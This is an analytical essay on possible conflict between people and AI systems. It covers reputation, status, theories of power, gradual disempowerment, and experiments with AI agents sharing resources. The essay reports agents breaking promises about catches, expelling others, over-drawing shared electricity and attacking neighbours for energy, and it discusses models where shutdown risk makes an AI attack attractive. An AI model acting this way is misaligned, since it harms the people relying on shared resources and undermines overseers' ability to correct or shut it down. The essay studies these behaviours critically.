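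Dafoe and colleagues describe conflict as often "a contest of expectations". If one country can convince another that it intends to stand firm, the other will back down. A reputation for resolve helps to win such contests, so it can be rational to fight over something trivial. Suppose that an AI system is in a dispute over an hour's electricity worth 1, and winning would take resources worth 5. The system would lose 4 on that dispute alone. But if standing firm makes its opponents in 20 later disputes 30 percentage points more likely to give way, and each dispute is worth 1, the reputation is worth 6 and the system should fight. With only ten later disputes, it should not fight, because the reputation would be worth only 3.

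An AI system that runs as a million copies could face a very large number of later disputes. If people treat the copies as one character, every other customer may learn to push harder when one copy gives in. Each copy then has a reason to be stubborn, but only if it cares what happens to the others. A new model may not inherit its predecessor's reputation. If people think the new model behaves differently, it won't benefit from the reputation the old one gained by standing firm.

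Perceived power also depends on what observers think other observers believe. If two observers each think a state is weak but believe the other thinks it is strong, the state may still get some deference. A humiliation is much more damaging when everyone knows that everyone else saw it. People and AI systems would therefore find it easier to make concessions in private. This is a reason against publishing test results and the terms of deals, although publishing them would help both sides judge each other's strength.

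Hobbes says that many duels begin with rash words and go ahead because one or both men fear disgrace. He expected duelling to remain honourable until refusing a challenge brought honour and making one brought shame. A quarrel over reputation may likewise be easier to prevent by changing what onlookers admire than by giving the parties more resources. For example, a president could more easily shut down a misbehaving AI system quietly, or agree to a reasonable compromise with it, if voters did not see either as weakness.

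### Rank for its own sake

Status is more strictly rival than most resources, because engineers can build more power stations but only one party can hold first place. Dafoe and colleagues point out that when one party's status changes, someone else's must change too, although admitting a new member to a large group may barely affect the existing members. Letting AI systems join a group, such as the parties that can sign contracts, might therefore lower people's status much less than giving those systems a higher rank.

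Some scholars think status matters more in war than material gain. Richard Ned Lebow attributes more than half of the wars since 1648 to the pursuit of standing, though other scholars who take status seriously doubt the figure. Wohlforth argues in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009) that people care strongly about their relative status even when it brings them nothing else. When several great powers have similar capabilities, their ranking is unclear, so they are more often dissatisfied and more likely to clash than when one power is far ahead.

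Wohlforth's argument implies that rivalry over rank between people and AI systems would be worst while the two were roughly equal, which is also when failed bargains would matter most. The ranking would be especially unclear if AI systems were far better at mathematics but far worse at repairing roofs. If an AI system were overwhelmingly strong, its higher rank would be clear, but it could still want people's land. The argument also depends on at least one side caring about status, which we can safely assume only of people.

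Earlier tests of the link between status and war got mixed results. Researchers typically compared a country's military and industrial strength with the number of foreign diplomats it received, and treated the gap as a measure of unrecognised merit. Michael Wallace found that larger gaps in the international system were followed by more war about 15 years later. James Lee Ray found no relationship among ten European powers between 1816 and 1970. Maurice East found that larger gaps were associated with less conflict among all states between 1946 and 1965.

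Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) improves on this method by giving more weight to diplomatic ties with high-status countries and by comparing each country with its own circle of rivals, since Mongolia is unlikely to measure itself against the United Kingdom. Renshon finds that countries with less status than their capabilities would suggest are more likely to start wars and smaller military disputes. Status within a country's own circle predicts this better than its rank in the world. Starting a conflict and winning one both raise a country's status over the next five and ten years, so a state may start a conflict as a calculated way to gain status, even without anger as a motive.

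In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019), the reviewers admire Renshon's book but doubt that it fully separates status from power. Renshon counts a country as dissatisfied if it has a lot of power and little status, so Robert Trager asks whether some findings about whom such countries attack simply reflect their power. Jack Levy adds that leaders use words like "prestige" loosely. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would sink to second place among the powers if it failed to protect Serbia. Renshon takes this as evidence that Russia fought mostly for status, but Levy thinks Russian leaders feared for their reputation for resolve, their influence in the Balkans and the balance of power. He notes that the minister's report to the tsar the next day was about preventing Austrian domination of the Balkans and contained little about honour.

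An experiment can separate the two motives more cleanly. For *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), Renshon had political and military leaders on a Harvard programme, and other people of similar backgrounds, play a game about war and peace with real money at stake. Participants could keep paying into a losing effort, and fear of losing status made them more likely to do so, although people with more power were less affected. If officials behave the same way, they might prolong a damaging standoff with an AI system to avoid looking beaten by a machine, even if the system doesn't care about its own rank.

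### Whether an AI system would care about its rank

People probably want status for its own sake because high rank helped their ancestors get food, allies and mates. AI systems have no such ancestry. Developers often train language models by comparing two answers and rewarding the better one. Although this slightly resembles a contest for rank, it seems more likely to produce a desire for approval than a desire to be above others, because both answers usually come from the same model, and the model loses nothing when another company's system does well.

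An AI system could want status as a means to other goals without any special training. People give more freedom and better terms to those they respect, so status would help with many goals. A system that valued status only for this reason would give it up once it stopped being useful, and would let a rival have higher status in exchange for resources such as electricity. Most conflict caused by this motive would come from disputes over reputation, which bargaining theory already covers.

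AI would most plausibly develop a stronger concern with perceived power by imitating humans. Human writing is full of pride, insults and revenge, and a language model learns by predicting that writing. For *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2025), Tiancheng Hu and colleagues had dozens of language models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". The "we" sentences were nearly twice as likely as the "they" sentences to be positive, and the "they" sentences were more than twice as likely to be negative. Filtering such language out of the data used for further training reduced the bias.

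These models had learned a human habit of speech, which is weaker than a motive. The "we" in their sentences usually referred to a group of people, and the models gave up nothing by writing those sentences. Still, an AI system that plays the part of an insulted rival may do as much damage as one with a real grievance if it has access to the power grid. The practical question is whether the habit persists when acting on it would interfere with the system's goals.

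### Prizes and mere categories

People's hostility towards AI may matter sooner than any pride on the AI's side. Two famous experiments suggest different causes for hostility between groups. In 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, aged about 11, to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They divided the boys into two groups, which at first did not know about each other, then had them compete in a tournament where only the winners received medals and pocket knives. The groups burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did little to reduce the hostility, but it faded when the groups had to cooperate, for example to restore the camp's water supply and to pull a truck that would not start.

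Sherif concluded that competition for things only one group can have causes hostility, and that goals neither group can reach alone reduce it. But some of the rivalry began before the boys competed for prizes. Boys who had only heard another group playing on what they considered their own baseball field wanted to challenge that group.

In experiments published in 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues gave groups no prize to compete for. They told schoolboys in Bristol that they had been grouped by, for example, whether they preferred the painter Klee or Kandinsky, but actually assigned them at random. Each boy then divided points worth small sums of money between other boys, identified only by number and group, and could not give himself any. The boys favoured their own group, sometimes even when this meant it got fewer points. In one set of choices, the options ranged from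 7 points for a boy in their own group and 1 for a boy in the other group to 19 and 25 points respectively. The chance to put their own group ahead shifted the boys' choices towards the lower options, even though these gave it fewer points.

Choices like these would also be a good test of whether an AI system wanted rank for its own sake. If a system could have 19 units of computing time while its rival got 25, but instead took 7 while its rival got 1, it would be giving up 12 units to have more than its rival. That choice would be little evidence of a desire for rank itself if the rival could use its 25 units to attack, or if the system expected someone to reward it for winning.

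Later research has weakened both studies. Sherif had run a similar camp in New York State in 1953, where the boys made friends before he divided them. They refused to turn on each other and came to suspect the staff of stirring up trouble, so he ended the study early. Gina Perry describes this camp in *The Lost Boys* (2018) and argues that the adults at Robbers Cave also encouraged the hostility they recorded. Robbers Cave also had only one pair of groups, regardless of how many boys took part.

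In Tajfel's design, a boy might have favoured his own group because he expected its members to favour him. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found that this favouritism largely disappeared when participants knew that their own reward did not depend on the others. Amélie Mummendey and colleagues found much less discrimination when participants handed out something unpleasant, such as bursts of noise, instead of money. Belonging to a category seems to make people a little more generous to their own group, which is a much weaker effect than making them want to hurt the other group.

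AI systems may show a weak form of the same preference. Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between products, scientific papers and films based on descriptions, some written by people and some by language models. The models tended to choose the items that other models had described. Nobody told them who wrote each description, so they may simply have preferred the style. But a preference for machine-written prose could still put people looking for work at a disadvantage, just as loyalty to other AI systems could.

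### Robots as a threat to jobs and to identity

Psychologists who study prejudice distinguish realistic threats, to people's safety, jobs or resources, from symbolic threats, to their values or identity. Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck applied this distinction to robots in *Can We Control It?* (2017). Some participants watched a video of robots that could disregard human commands, and others watched robots that could not. The first group found the robots more threatening, both to jobs and safety and to human uniqueness. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots in general and were more opposed to robotics research.

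Nobody in the study had lost a job or electricity to a robot, so the realistic part of the threat was a fear of future material loss. Evidence that robots would take no jobs or resources might remove that fear. The fear of being less special would remain, even if electricity were cheap. Changing the design of robots might do more to reduce it. In related work, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2016) found that very humanlike robots seemed especially threatening when people also believed that robots could outperform them.

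Surveys suggest that both kinds of worry are common. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of American adults, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. About half expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships. These expected harms are closer to symbolic threats than to fears about land or energy, although a worried person may have both in mind.

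Fear of machines can also affect how people see one another. Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray (2020) found that thinking about robot workers could make people less prejudiced against other humans, apparently because the differences between humans seemed smaller by comparison. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz (2020) found that people who worried more about automation had more negative views of immigrants. A politician could presumably encourage either reaction. The first would make it easier to think of humans as one side in a conflict with AI, while the second would keep the conflict between groups of people.

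This evidence is mostly about opinions, which are weak evidence about war. People who oppose robotics research in a survey after watching a video may soon forget about it. Robbers Cave is the only one of these experiments in which participants carried out raids, and it involved prizes, days of competition and possibly some help from the staff. Fear without material loss would most likely lead to pressure for bans, stricter rules and shutdowns, most of which people can pursue peacefully and some of which may be wise.

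But in Saklakov's model, a higher risk of shutdown makes a desperate attack more attractive to an AI system. Frightened people who had lost nothing could make a fight more likely by raising that risk, if the system was strong enough to consider fighting. The remedy that worked at Robbers Cave was a job that neither group could do alone. It would be available only while AI systems still needed people's help.

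## What social and political theories of power predict

Bargaining theorists study who would win a fight and what each side would accept to avoid one. Political theorists have also studied how some people come to control others when nobody is threatening to fight. Their theories help us judge whether people could lose their position to AI peacefully.

Suppose a country lets an AI system decide each night how much electricity every factory, data centre and district will get the next day. A company owns the system, an energy minister can overrule it, and voters can remove the minister. Whether the people still control their electricity depends on what counts as power.

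### Who wins the open disputes

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl starts from the idea that one party has power over another if it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do. A policeman who sends drivers down a side street has power over them, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to their usual side does not, since they would do so anyway.

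Dahl measures power by subtracting one probability from another:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the chance of a response if the first party acts, and p₂ is the chance of the same response if it doesn't. Suppose the minister approves a cut to the steelworks' supply 90 percent of the time when the system recommends one, and 20 percent when it doesn't. The system's power over the minister in this matter is 0.7. Now suppose the system puts hospitals first 95 percent of the time when the minister asks, and 90 percent when the minister says nothing. The minister's power over the system is only 0.05, because the system already does what the minister wants. A low score for people therefore doesn't show that they have lost control.

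Dahl confined his definition to relations among people, mainly to keep the subject manageable. Since he counted offices and governments as actors, his definition extends easily to an AI system that does a grid operator's job. He also warned that power over different things can't be added up. He could make ten students turn up for a Friday exam, and the local police could stop about half of the illegal parking near his office, but he saw no way to say which of them had more power. Likewise, an AI system might have great power over electricity and none over the courts, so the question of whether AI has more power than people may have no single answer.

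A researcher applying this approach would list the open disputes over electricity and count how often each side got its way. If the minister and the residents kept winning, that would be evidence against the claim that they had lost power. But the researcher would also have to check where each side's position came from. Dahl describes a company president whose orders are always obeyed, though an investigation finds that the head of sales first suggested every one of them. A minister who signs only what the system has drafted is like that president.

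### What never becomes a dispute

In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that measuring power by counting disputes overlooks the power to prevent them. Someone who controls the agenda can limit debate to topics that don't threaten their interests. Suppose an AI system offers a minister three electricity schedules every night, and none of them reduces the supply to the data centres the system runs on. The minister could win every argument about the three schedules without deciding how much electricity the system should get.

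This theory predicts that few disputes will arise over matters where the system or its owner could lose a lot. If residents' complaints about the data centres led to public debate and sometimes a change of policy, that would count against the theory. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for not separating issues that someone covertly suppresses from issues that a general bias in the institutions keeps out.

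In the electricity case, if the system worked out a fourth schedule and discarded it, its logs might show this, which would make covert control easier to detect than in a town hall. But if its designers used data only from homes with electricity meters, the system would never consider villages without meters, and its logs would not show the omission.

In 1974 the sociologist Steven Lukes added a third kind of power, the power to shape what people want so that they have no complaints. Suppose the system's phone app praises households that leave the heating off on winter evenings, until most people think evening heating is selfish. They then ask for less electricity and are content with less. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper on AI and culture, argues that people would not recognise such a change as a loss, because culture forms the preferences they use to judge it. It concludes that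 elections, consumer boycotts and public consultations would give too little protection.

This theory risks being impossible to disprove. If we take complaints as evidence that people are unhappy and silence as evidence that someone has manipulated them, nothing could show that they are satisfied. One test would be to give randomly chosen districts full information about the alternatives and several months of cheap evening heating. The theory would look wrong in this case if residents still preferred cold evenings afterwards, and more plausible if they changed their minds, although the experimenters might have influenced them too.

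People can also benefit from a system without having power over it. Lukes and Haglund's *Power and Luck* discusses when to call such people powerful and when to call them merely lucky. A steelworks might get cheap electricity because the system's formula happens to reward steady demand. If the government changed the formula and the steelworks got it changed back, the steelworks would have power. If it just paid the higher price, it had been lucky, and correcting the formula would be enough to help everyone else.

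### Power through rules and social position

In 2005, the international relations scholars Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall sorted these ideas into four kinds of power. (This is not the Barnett who proposed giving AI systems their freedom.) The kinds differ in whether power works through what parties do to one another or by making the parties what they are, and in whether it works directly or at a distance. The table applies all four to the electricity system.

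| Kind of power | How it works | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | One party directly controls another | The system cuts off a factory that exceeds its limit | The factory ignores the limit and keeps its supply |
| Institutional | Rules affect people at a distance | A ten-year-old formula favours whoever used the most electricity then | Changing the formula makes no difference to who gets electricity |
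| Structural | Social positions give people different abilities and interests | A few people can instruct the system, and everyone else can only apply to it | Applicants get what they need as easily as those who give instructions |
| Productive | Shared categories shape how people see themselves and others | Residents of homes classed as "flexible" come to think their needs matter less | The label changes neither how residents see themselves nor how others treat them |

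Barnett and Duvall think these kinds of power work together, so finding one does not rule out the others. In the electricity case, even a perfectly obedient AI system could leave most people with less structural power. If only the minister's office and the owner could instruct it, everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

### Consent and violence

In *Reflections on Violence*, the philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) argued that most political theorists confused power with violence. She held that power exists when people act together, so it always requires many people, whereas violence relies on tools and can, up to a point, be carried out by a few. She observed that a government is always better armed than its people, but that this advantage lasts only as long as soldiers and police obey. Once they stop, the weapons may change hands, as happened within hours in the Hungarian revolution.

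On Arendt's view, the AI system's decisions would hold only as long as engineers carried them out and customers tolerated them. If the engineers refused to cut off a district, the system could do nothing about it. If nearly everyone rejected the system but its human staff went on obeying it for years, that would count against her theory. But she allows that a powerless regime can survive for a long time if nobody tests it, which makes the theory harder to refute.

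Arendt thought that robot soldiers could be an exception to the rule that rulers need support, because they could let one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased. Similarly, an AI system that operated electrical switches remotely and had machines to guard and repair the power lines would not need human engineers, so it could withstand a strike by them. Arendt also thought that Gandhi's non-violent campaign against British rule would have ended in a massacre if he had faced Stalin. Refusing to cooperate therefore protects people only from a ruler who needs them or has some other reason for restraint.

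Hannah Arendt used the phrase "rule by Nobody" for a bureaucracy in which no one can be held responsible. A resident whose street went dark might hear from the minister that the system had decided, from the company that the system had followed the law, and from lawmakers that they had left the details to experts. Arendt thought such rule was among the strongest causes of the unrest of the 1960s.

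The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville feared that people might not rebel at all. Clark's *The Veto Variable* quotes a passage in which Tocqueville imagines a power that is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild" and keeps people in perpetual childhood. Whether Arendt or Tocqueville is the better guide probably depends on how well the system works. Blackouts that nobody takes responsibility for would make people angry, but reliable electricity would give them little reason to learn how the grid works or object to how it is run.

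### Losing power without a seizure

Under most of these theories, though not Dahl's, people can lose power without an open dispute. Suppose that in the first year, the ministry's engineers check the AI system's schedules and the minister rejects one in five. The schedules improve, so rejections fall to one in fifty, and the ministry stops replacing engineers who retire. After the last engineer leaves, the minister can still legally reject a schedule but has nobody who can draw up another. The minister has gradually lost power, although the system never threatened anyone.

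The minister can lose control without anyone else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that several parties can lose control at the same time. For example, the electricity system might rely on forecasts from a second AI system that sets prices, while the second relies on the first. The minister, the owner, the voters and both AI systems might then all be unable to steer the results, which would leave people with no opponent to fight or bargain with.

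### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of reasoning from one ministry to a whole society. Their argument has six steps:

1. States, markets and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them in line partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because states, markets and cultures depend on human work and thought.
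3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where society already rewards things that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A problem in one area makes the others worse, as when rich companies use their money to influence the law.
6. If states, markets and cultures all drift in this way, people could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

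The second step, which is the most original, is that people are protected because institutions and culture depend on them. An employer has to pay workers enough to keep them, and a government has to keep enough soldiers and taxpayers on its side. Culture depends on people to write songs and pass them on, so songs that nobody likes tend to disappear. Nobody designed these protections, and they are easy to overlook because they have always been there.

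A strike shows how such protection can weaken. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue by taxing workers. If a tenth of them stop work, it loses 8 percent of its revenue. If AI companies come to pay 90 percent of the taxes and workers only 10 percent, the same strike costs the government 1 percent. The workers would still have the right to strike, but the government would have much less reason to meet their demands.

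Some governments get most of their money from oil rather than from taxing their people's work, so they have less reason to look after their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, compares a future AI-funded government to these states. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on jobs and services for citizens while giving them little say in how they are ruled. These two countries may be the better warning about AI, because they show that people can be comfortable and still have little power.

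Some people would not be satisfied with comfort if they lacked power. In Mohseni's model, an AI system with modest goals has little reason to harm people who care only about what they consume, because satisfying them takes few resources. If people also value being able to correct the AI, they will be worse off than before unless it cares about them enough to accept correction.

### Whether law or resistance would stop the drift

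The third step of the argument is the most open to challenge, because some kinds of influence don't depend on work. A pensioner's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and pensioners do well in many democracies even though few employers need them. Shareholders can dismiss a company's managers without working there. People who own the electricity system and elect the minister who supervises it could keep control after the last engineer retires, provided the law requires the ministry to keep someone who can check how the system is run.

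Norway's experience suggests that citizens can keep their political power when the state becomes rich from oil. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund under parliament's control. But the state still needed its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway's experience doesn't show that democracy would last if the state needed none of these.

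Those who expect gradual disempowerment can reply that laws need people to enforce them, and that those who gain from AI will use their wealth to change the laws. Timing therefore matters, and *Position* recommends taxing AI before governments lose their reason to do so. But a government funded by such a tax would depend on AI companies much as an oil state depends on oil, so the tax could create the problem it is meant to solve. Paying the money directly to citizens would help them financially, but would protect their power only if the government could not easily stop the payments.

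*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article that proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, addresses the objection that such corporations would hasten human disempowerment. It replies that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that the remedies for some kinds of disempowerment will have to be political. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a political remedy would still be available once the corporations were rich.

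Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers and ignore reactions that could slow AI down, such as protests and organised opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals who lose their jobs to AI may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

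He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies use AI. Some countries might therefore keep people in charge of their electricity while others did not, though competition from less careful countries would make this harder.

Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people would resist than that their resistance would succeed. By his own account, the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the looms stayed. His objection therefore weakens the prediction that the decline would be peaceful more than the prediction of disempowerment. If he is right, people might still lose power, but after much conflict.

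People are more likely to resist losses they can see. A family notices when its electricity bill doubles or when one of its members loses a job to a machine. If *Memetic Capture* is right, people would be much less likely to notice a slow change in what they want. Resistance may also come too late. People have the most leverage while the electricity system still depends on them, but securing lasting rights over the system would seem least urgent then.

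### Owners against everyone else

If there were a conflict, it might be between groups of people rather than between humanity and AI. Theories of class predict that people would divide according to their place in the economy. In Arendt's account of Marx, a ruling class uses the state's violence but gets its power from its role in production. The owners of the electricity system and its data centres would then face people who had lost their jobs and struggled to pay their bills. The owners would use the AI system as a weapon, much as Marx thought they used factories.

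The same reasoning suggests that the owners are also at risk in the long run. If the AI system chose its own investments, hired its own contractors and managed the power stations, the owners would have no role in production either and would hold only a legal claim to the profits. By Marx's test, the system would be starting to look like the ruling class.

Theories of elites focus on small, organised groups, whether or not those groups own anything. *Studying Power*, from Who Rules America, follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the chance of getting one's way even against resistance. By that definition, the elite in the electricity case might be a few officials and executives who have the passwords to instruct the system.

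Nationalising the system would help to show which theory was right. If ownership is what matters, taking the system away from the company should reduce the conflict, whereas if access matters, officials would replace the executives and everyone else would be no better off. Mohseni makes a similar point about AI that remains a tool. The second party in his model is then the people who control the AI, and what matters is how much they care about everyone else.

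Jobs and loyalties would tie some workers to the owners of AI. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" made up of entrepreneurs and ordinary workers whose livelihoods depend on the industry, opposed by groups that AI has left without work or independence. An electrician who maintains data centres might side with the owner against neighbours who have lost their jobs.

### Alliances of people and AI systems

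Once AI systems can make their own deals, they might also choose sides. Suppose the owners, the public and a group of AI systems are dividing 100 units of electricity, and any two can impose a division on the third. The AI systems offer to support the owners in return for 20 units, leaving the owners 80. The public asks for 50 in return for its support, leaving them 50. The owners would get more by siding with the AI systems than with other humans.

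The deal may not last. The public, left with nothing, could offer the AI systems 30 units and keep 70, which would leave both better off. The owners could then offer the public 75 and keep 25. Whatever the division, the party that gets least can propose another that gives more to itself and one of the others. Simple self-interest should therefore lead to shifting alliances, unless some parties can bind themselves to stay together. Self-interest gives the two human parties no special reason to do so.

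An AI system would also have a strong reason to seek human allies while it still needed people to repair its servers or defend it in court. Governments might seek AI allies in their rivalries with one another. A war could then have people and AI systems on both sides, and the AI systems on each side might have more in common with their human allies than with the AI systems they were fighting.

### When the line would run between people and AI

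The conflict would be between humanity and AI only if each side stayed united. Arendt observes that slaves always outnumbered their masters, who ruled them by being better organised and supporting one another. Copies of one AI system might easily organise and support one another. Systems with different goals would have less reason to do so, but if the law let people delete any AI system at will, they would all have an interest in changing that law.

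To unite against an AI, people would need to face a common danger that none of them could escape by changing sides. An AI running the electricity system would divide them if it cut off only the poorest districts. If it instead used so much electricity for its own purposes that water pumps failed everywhere, owners and officials would be in the same danger as everyone else. People would also have to believe that they could not make a separate deal for their own safety, since a credible promise to spare one city might keep that city out of the fight.

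The owners' position would probably change most. As long as they can direct the system or switch it off, they gain from its strength and have reason to defend it. If it stops obeying them and no longer needs their help, their money protects them only if the system respects property rights. A conflict could therefore begin among people over who controls AI and turn into one between people and AI once the owners lost control. By then, people might have spent years strengthening AI systems to use against each other.

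## What current AI agents do when resources or control are at stake

Whether people and AI systems fight will depend partly on what the systems do when electricity runs short or someone tries to shut them down. Researchers can test this on a small scale with AI agents, which are language models that take a series of actions instead of just answering a question. They have given agents simulated lakes and power supplies to share, put them in charge of simulated rival nuclear-armed countries, and warned them mid-task that a shutdown was coming.

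An agent's behaviour in such a test can have several explanations. Suppose an agent that schedules a city's electricity gives its own servers more than the rules allow. It may be imitating the scheming machines common in human writing, it may have misread a vague rule, or it may need the electricity to finish the job its owner gave it. It may also have a stable preference for more electricity, which would be the most worrying explanation because neither a clearer rule nor a different job would remove it. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing one part of the test at a time, such as the rule or the job.

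| Possible explanation | Control condition | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is playing a role from human writing | Keep the choices and payoffs but remove the story | It stops taking extra electricity |
| It is responding to the wording of the prompt | State the same rule more clearly | It stops |
| It needs the electricity for its task | Let it finish the task first | It stops |
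| It has a stable preference for more electricity | Make all of these changes and charge it for the extra | It carries on |

More than one explanation can be true. An agent might take electricity for its task only because the rule against it was vague.

### Shared resources

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a fishing lake or a pasture, or run factories that pollute. Each month, the agents decide how much to take and then talk to each other. On the pasture, each sheep eats a hectare of grass a month, and the remaining grass then doubles, up to 100 hectares. Fifty sheep can graze there indefinitely, but 60 would run out of grass in the third month. The best models of the time sustained the resource in about 54 percent of cases.

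When a pasture collapses, the agents may have been greedy, or they may not have foreseen what would happen if everyone did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a condition that helps distinguish these causes. The researchers tell each agent the most it can take without the resource shrinking if everyone takes that much. If the agents then hold back, the collapse was mostly due to a lack of foresight.

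Newer models still struggle when the resource is scarce. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the fishery where agents can starve. Each condition had 40 runs, five per model. With plenty of fish, the group got through all 12 rounds without starvation in 52.5 percent of runs. When the agents could also write and vote on binding laws, the figure was 75 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. When the lake could feed only four of the five agents, starvation occurred in every run without laws and in 39 of the 40 runs with them. These figures are not comparable with GovSim's 54 percent, because Rehm also counts starvation as a failure.

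The agents often proposed laws that would expel a member to save the rest, but then voted them down. They also tended to put themselves first. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85 percent of the time when they removed another agent and 3 percent of the time when they removed Qwen itself. But when Rehm changed one sentence of the prompt and kept the law the same, agents' approval of their own removal ranged from 2.5 to 91 percent, so this preference is not very stable. A shared stockpile helped more than laws alone. With 100 units in the treasury, 11 of 40 groups avoided starvation, ten of them without expelling anyone.

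An experiment with electricity comes closer to the example of the city and the data centre. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 draw on a shared reserve that refills fastest when it is half full. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity, but did not ask it to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate. Demand on the reserve stayed at 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a round, and only the refill rate changed between conditions. Each model had ten runs in each condition.

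| Fastest possible refill per round | Average shortfall below the half-full level |
|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | None |
| 11 kWh | Almost none |
| 10 kWh | 13 to 36 percent, depending on the model |
| 9.17 kWh | 39 to 58 percent |

The agents left the reserve in good condition when it refilled quickly, so the prompt alone did not make them drain it. They could also have avoided draining it when it refilled slowly. At the slowest rate, the four agents could have kept the level roughly steady by using about 1.8 kWh less a night, under 5 percent of their total demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculate that even purely selfish agents would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round 95 percent as much as the one before. At 90 percent, they would have drained it about as badly as the worst model did.

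The agents therefore behaved like impatient players carrying out an assigned task. If future systems are this impatient, keeping the peace through trade, as Salib and Goldstein propose, will be harder because it depends on AI systems valuing later deals highly. Telling the agents how much they could safely take, as in GovSim, would show whether they failed to think ahead or gave the future little weight.

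Cooperation can be equally hard to interpret. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), agents could pay to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen with a given probability. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite split the cost evenly almost every time, even when the probability was zero and it lost half of what it could have had, so its cooperation looks more like a habit than a response to the risk. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing when there was no risk. At a 10 percent risk it usually paid an even share, although this cost the group 45 percent of the best possible result. Grok 4.20 did worst, losing 80 percent on average.

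More reasoning does not reliably make agents more cooperative either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason contributed less to a common fund than traditional models. In Rehm's scarcest fishery, however, extended reasoning raised the share of groups that avoided starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, though every successful group had removed members.

Agents also break promises about what they will take. In a fishing game in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch nothing, then took five fish after working out that the lake could sustain the catch. In another case, it announced that it would take two fish but took none because it did not trust the reported total. Even when an agent takes less than it promised, breaking the promise makes deals harder to rely on.

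The owners' instructions may matter as much as the model. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for games of this kind, using words such as "altruistic" in half of the prompts and words such as "selfish" in the other half. They then simulated users who copied whichever combination of model and instruction earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over as users copied them, and the groups did badly.

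### Killing for food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where moving uses energy, food restores it, and an agent that runs out dies. The agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt did not tell them to survive. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food, so killing the other could at best delay the survivor's death. Some agents' prompts included an extra sentence saying they were players in a simulation game.

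| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The other four models never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because its aggression reflected a real survival instinct. But it could equally have been playing whatever role the prompt suggested. The standard prompt tells agents they can "attack and kill" others and asks for their "thoughts and feelings", which encourages a story about survival. Milder words for attacking gave similar results, but the prompt still said agents would die. A better control would keep the rules but call energy "credits" and death "leaving the list".

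The samples are also small. Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials for each model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under one prompt and one of six under the other. A gap at least that wide would appear about 8 percent of the time even if the prompt had no effect.

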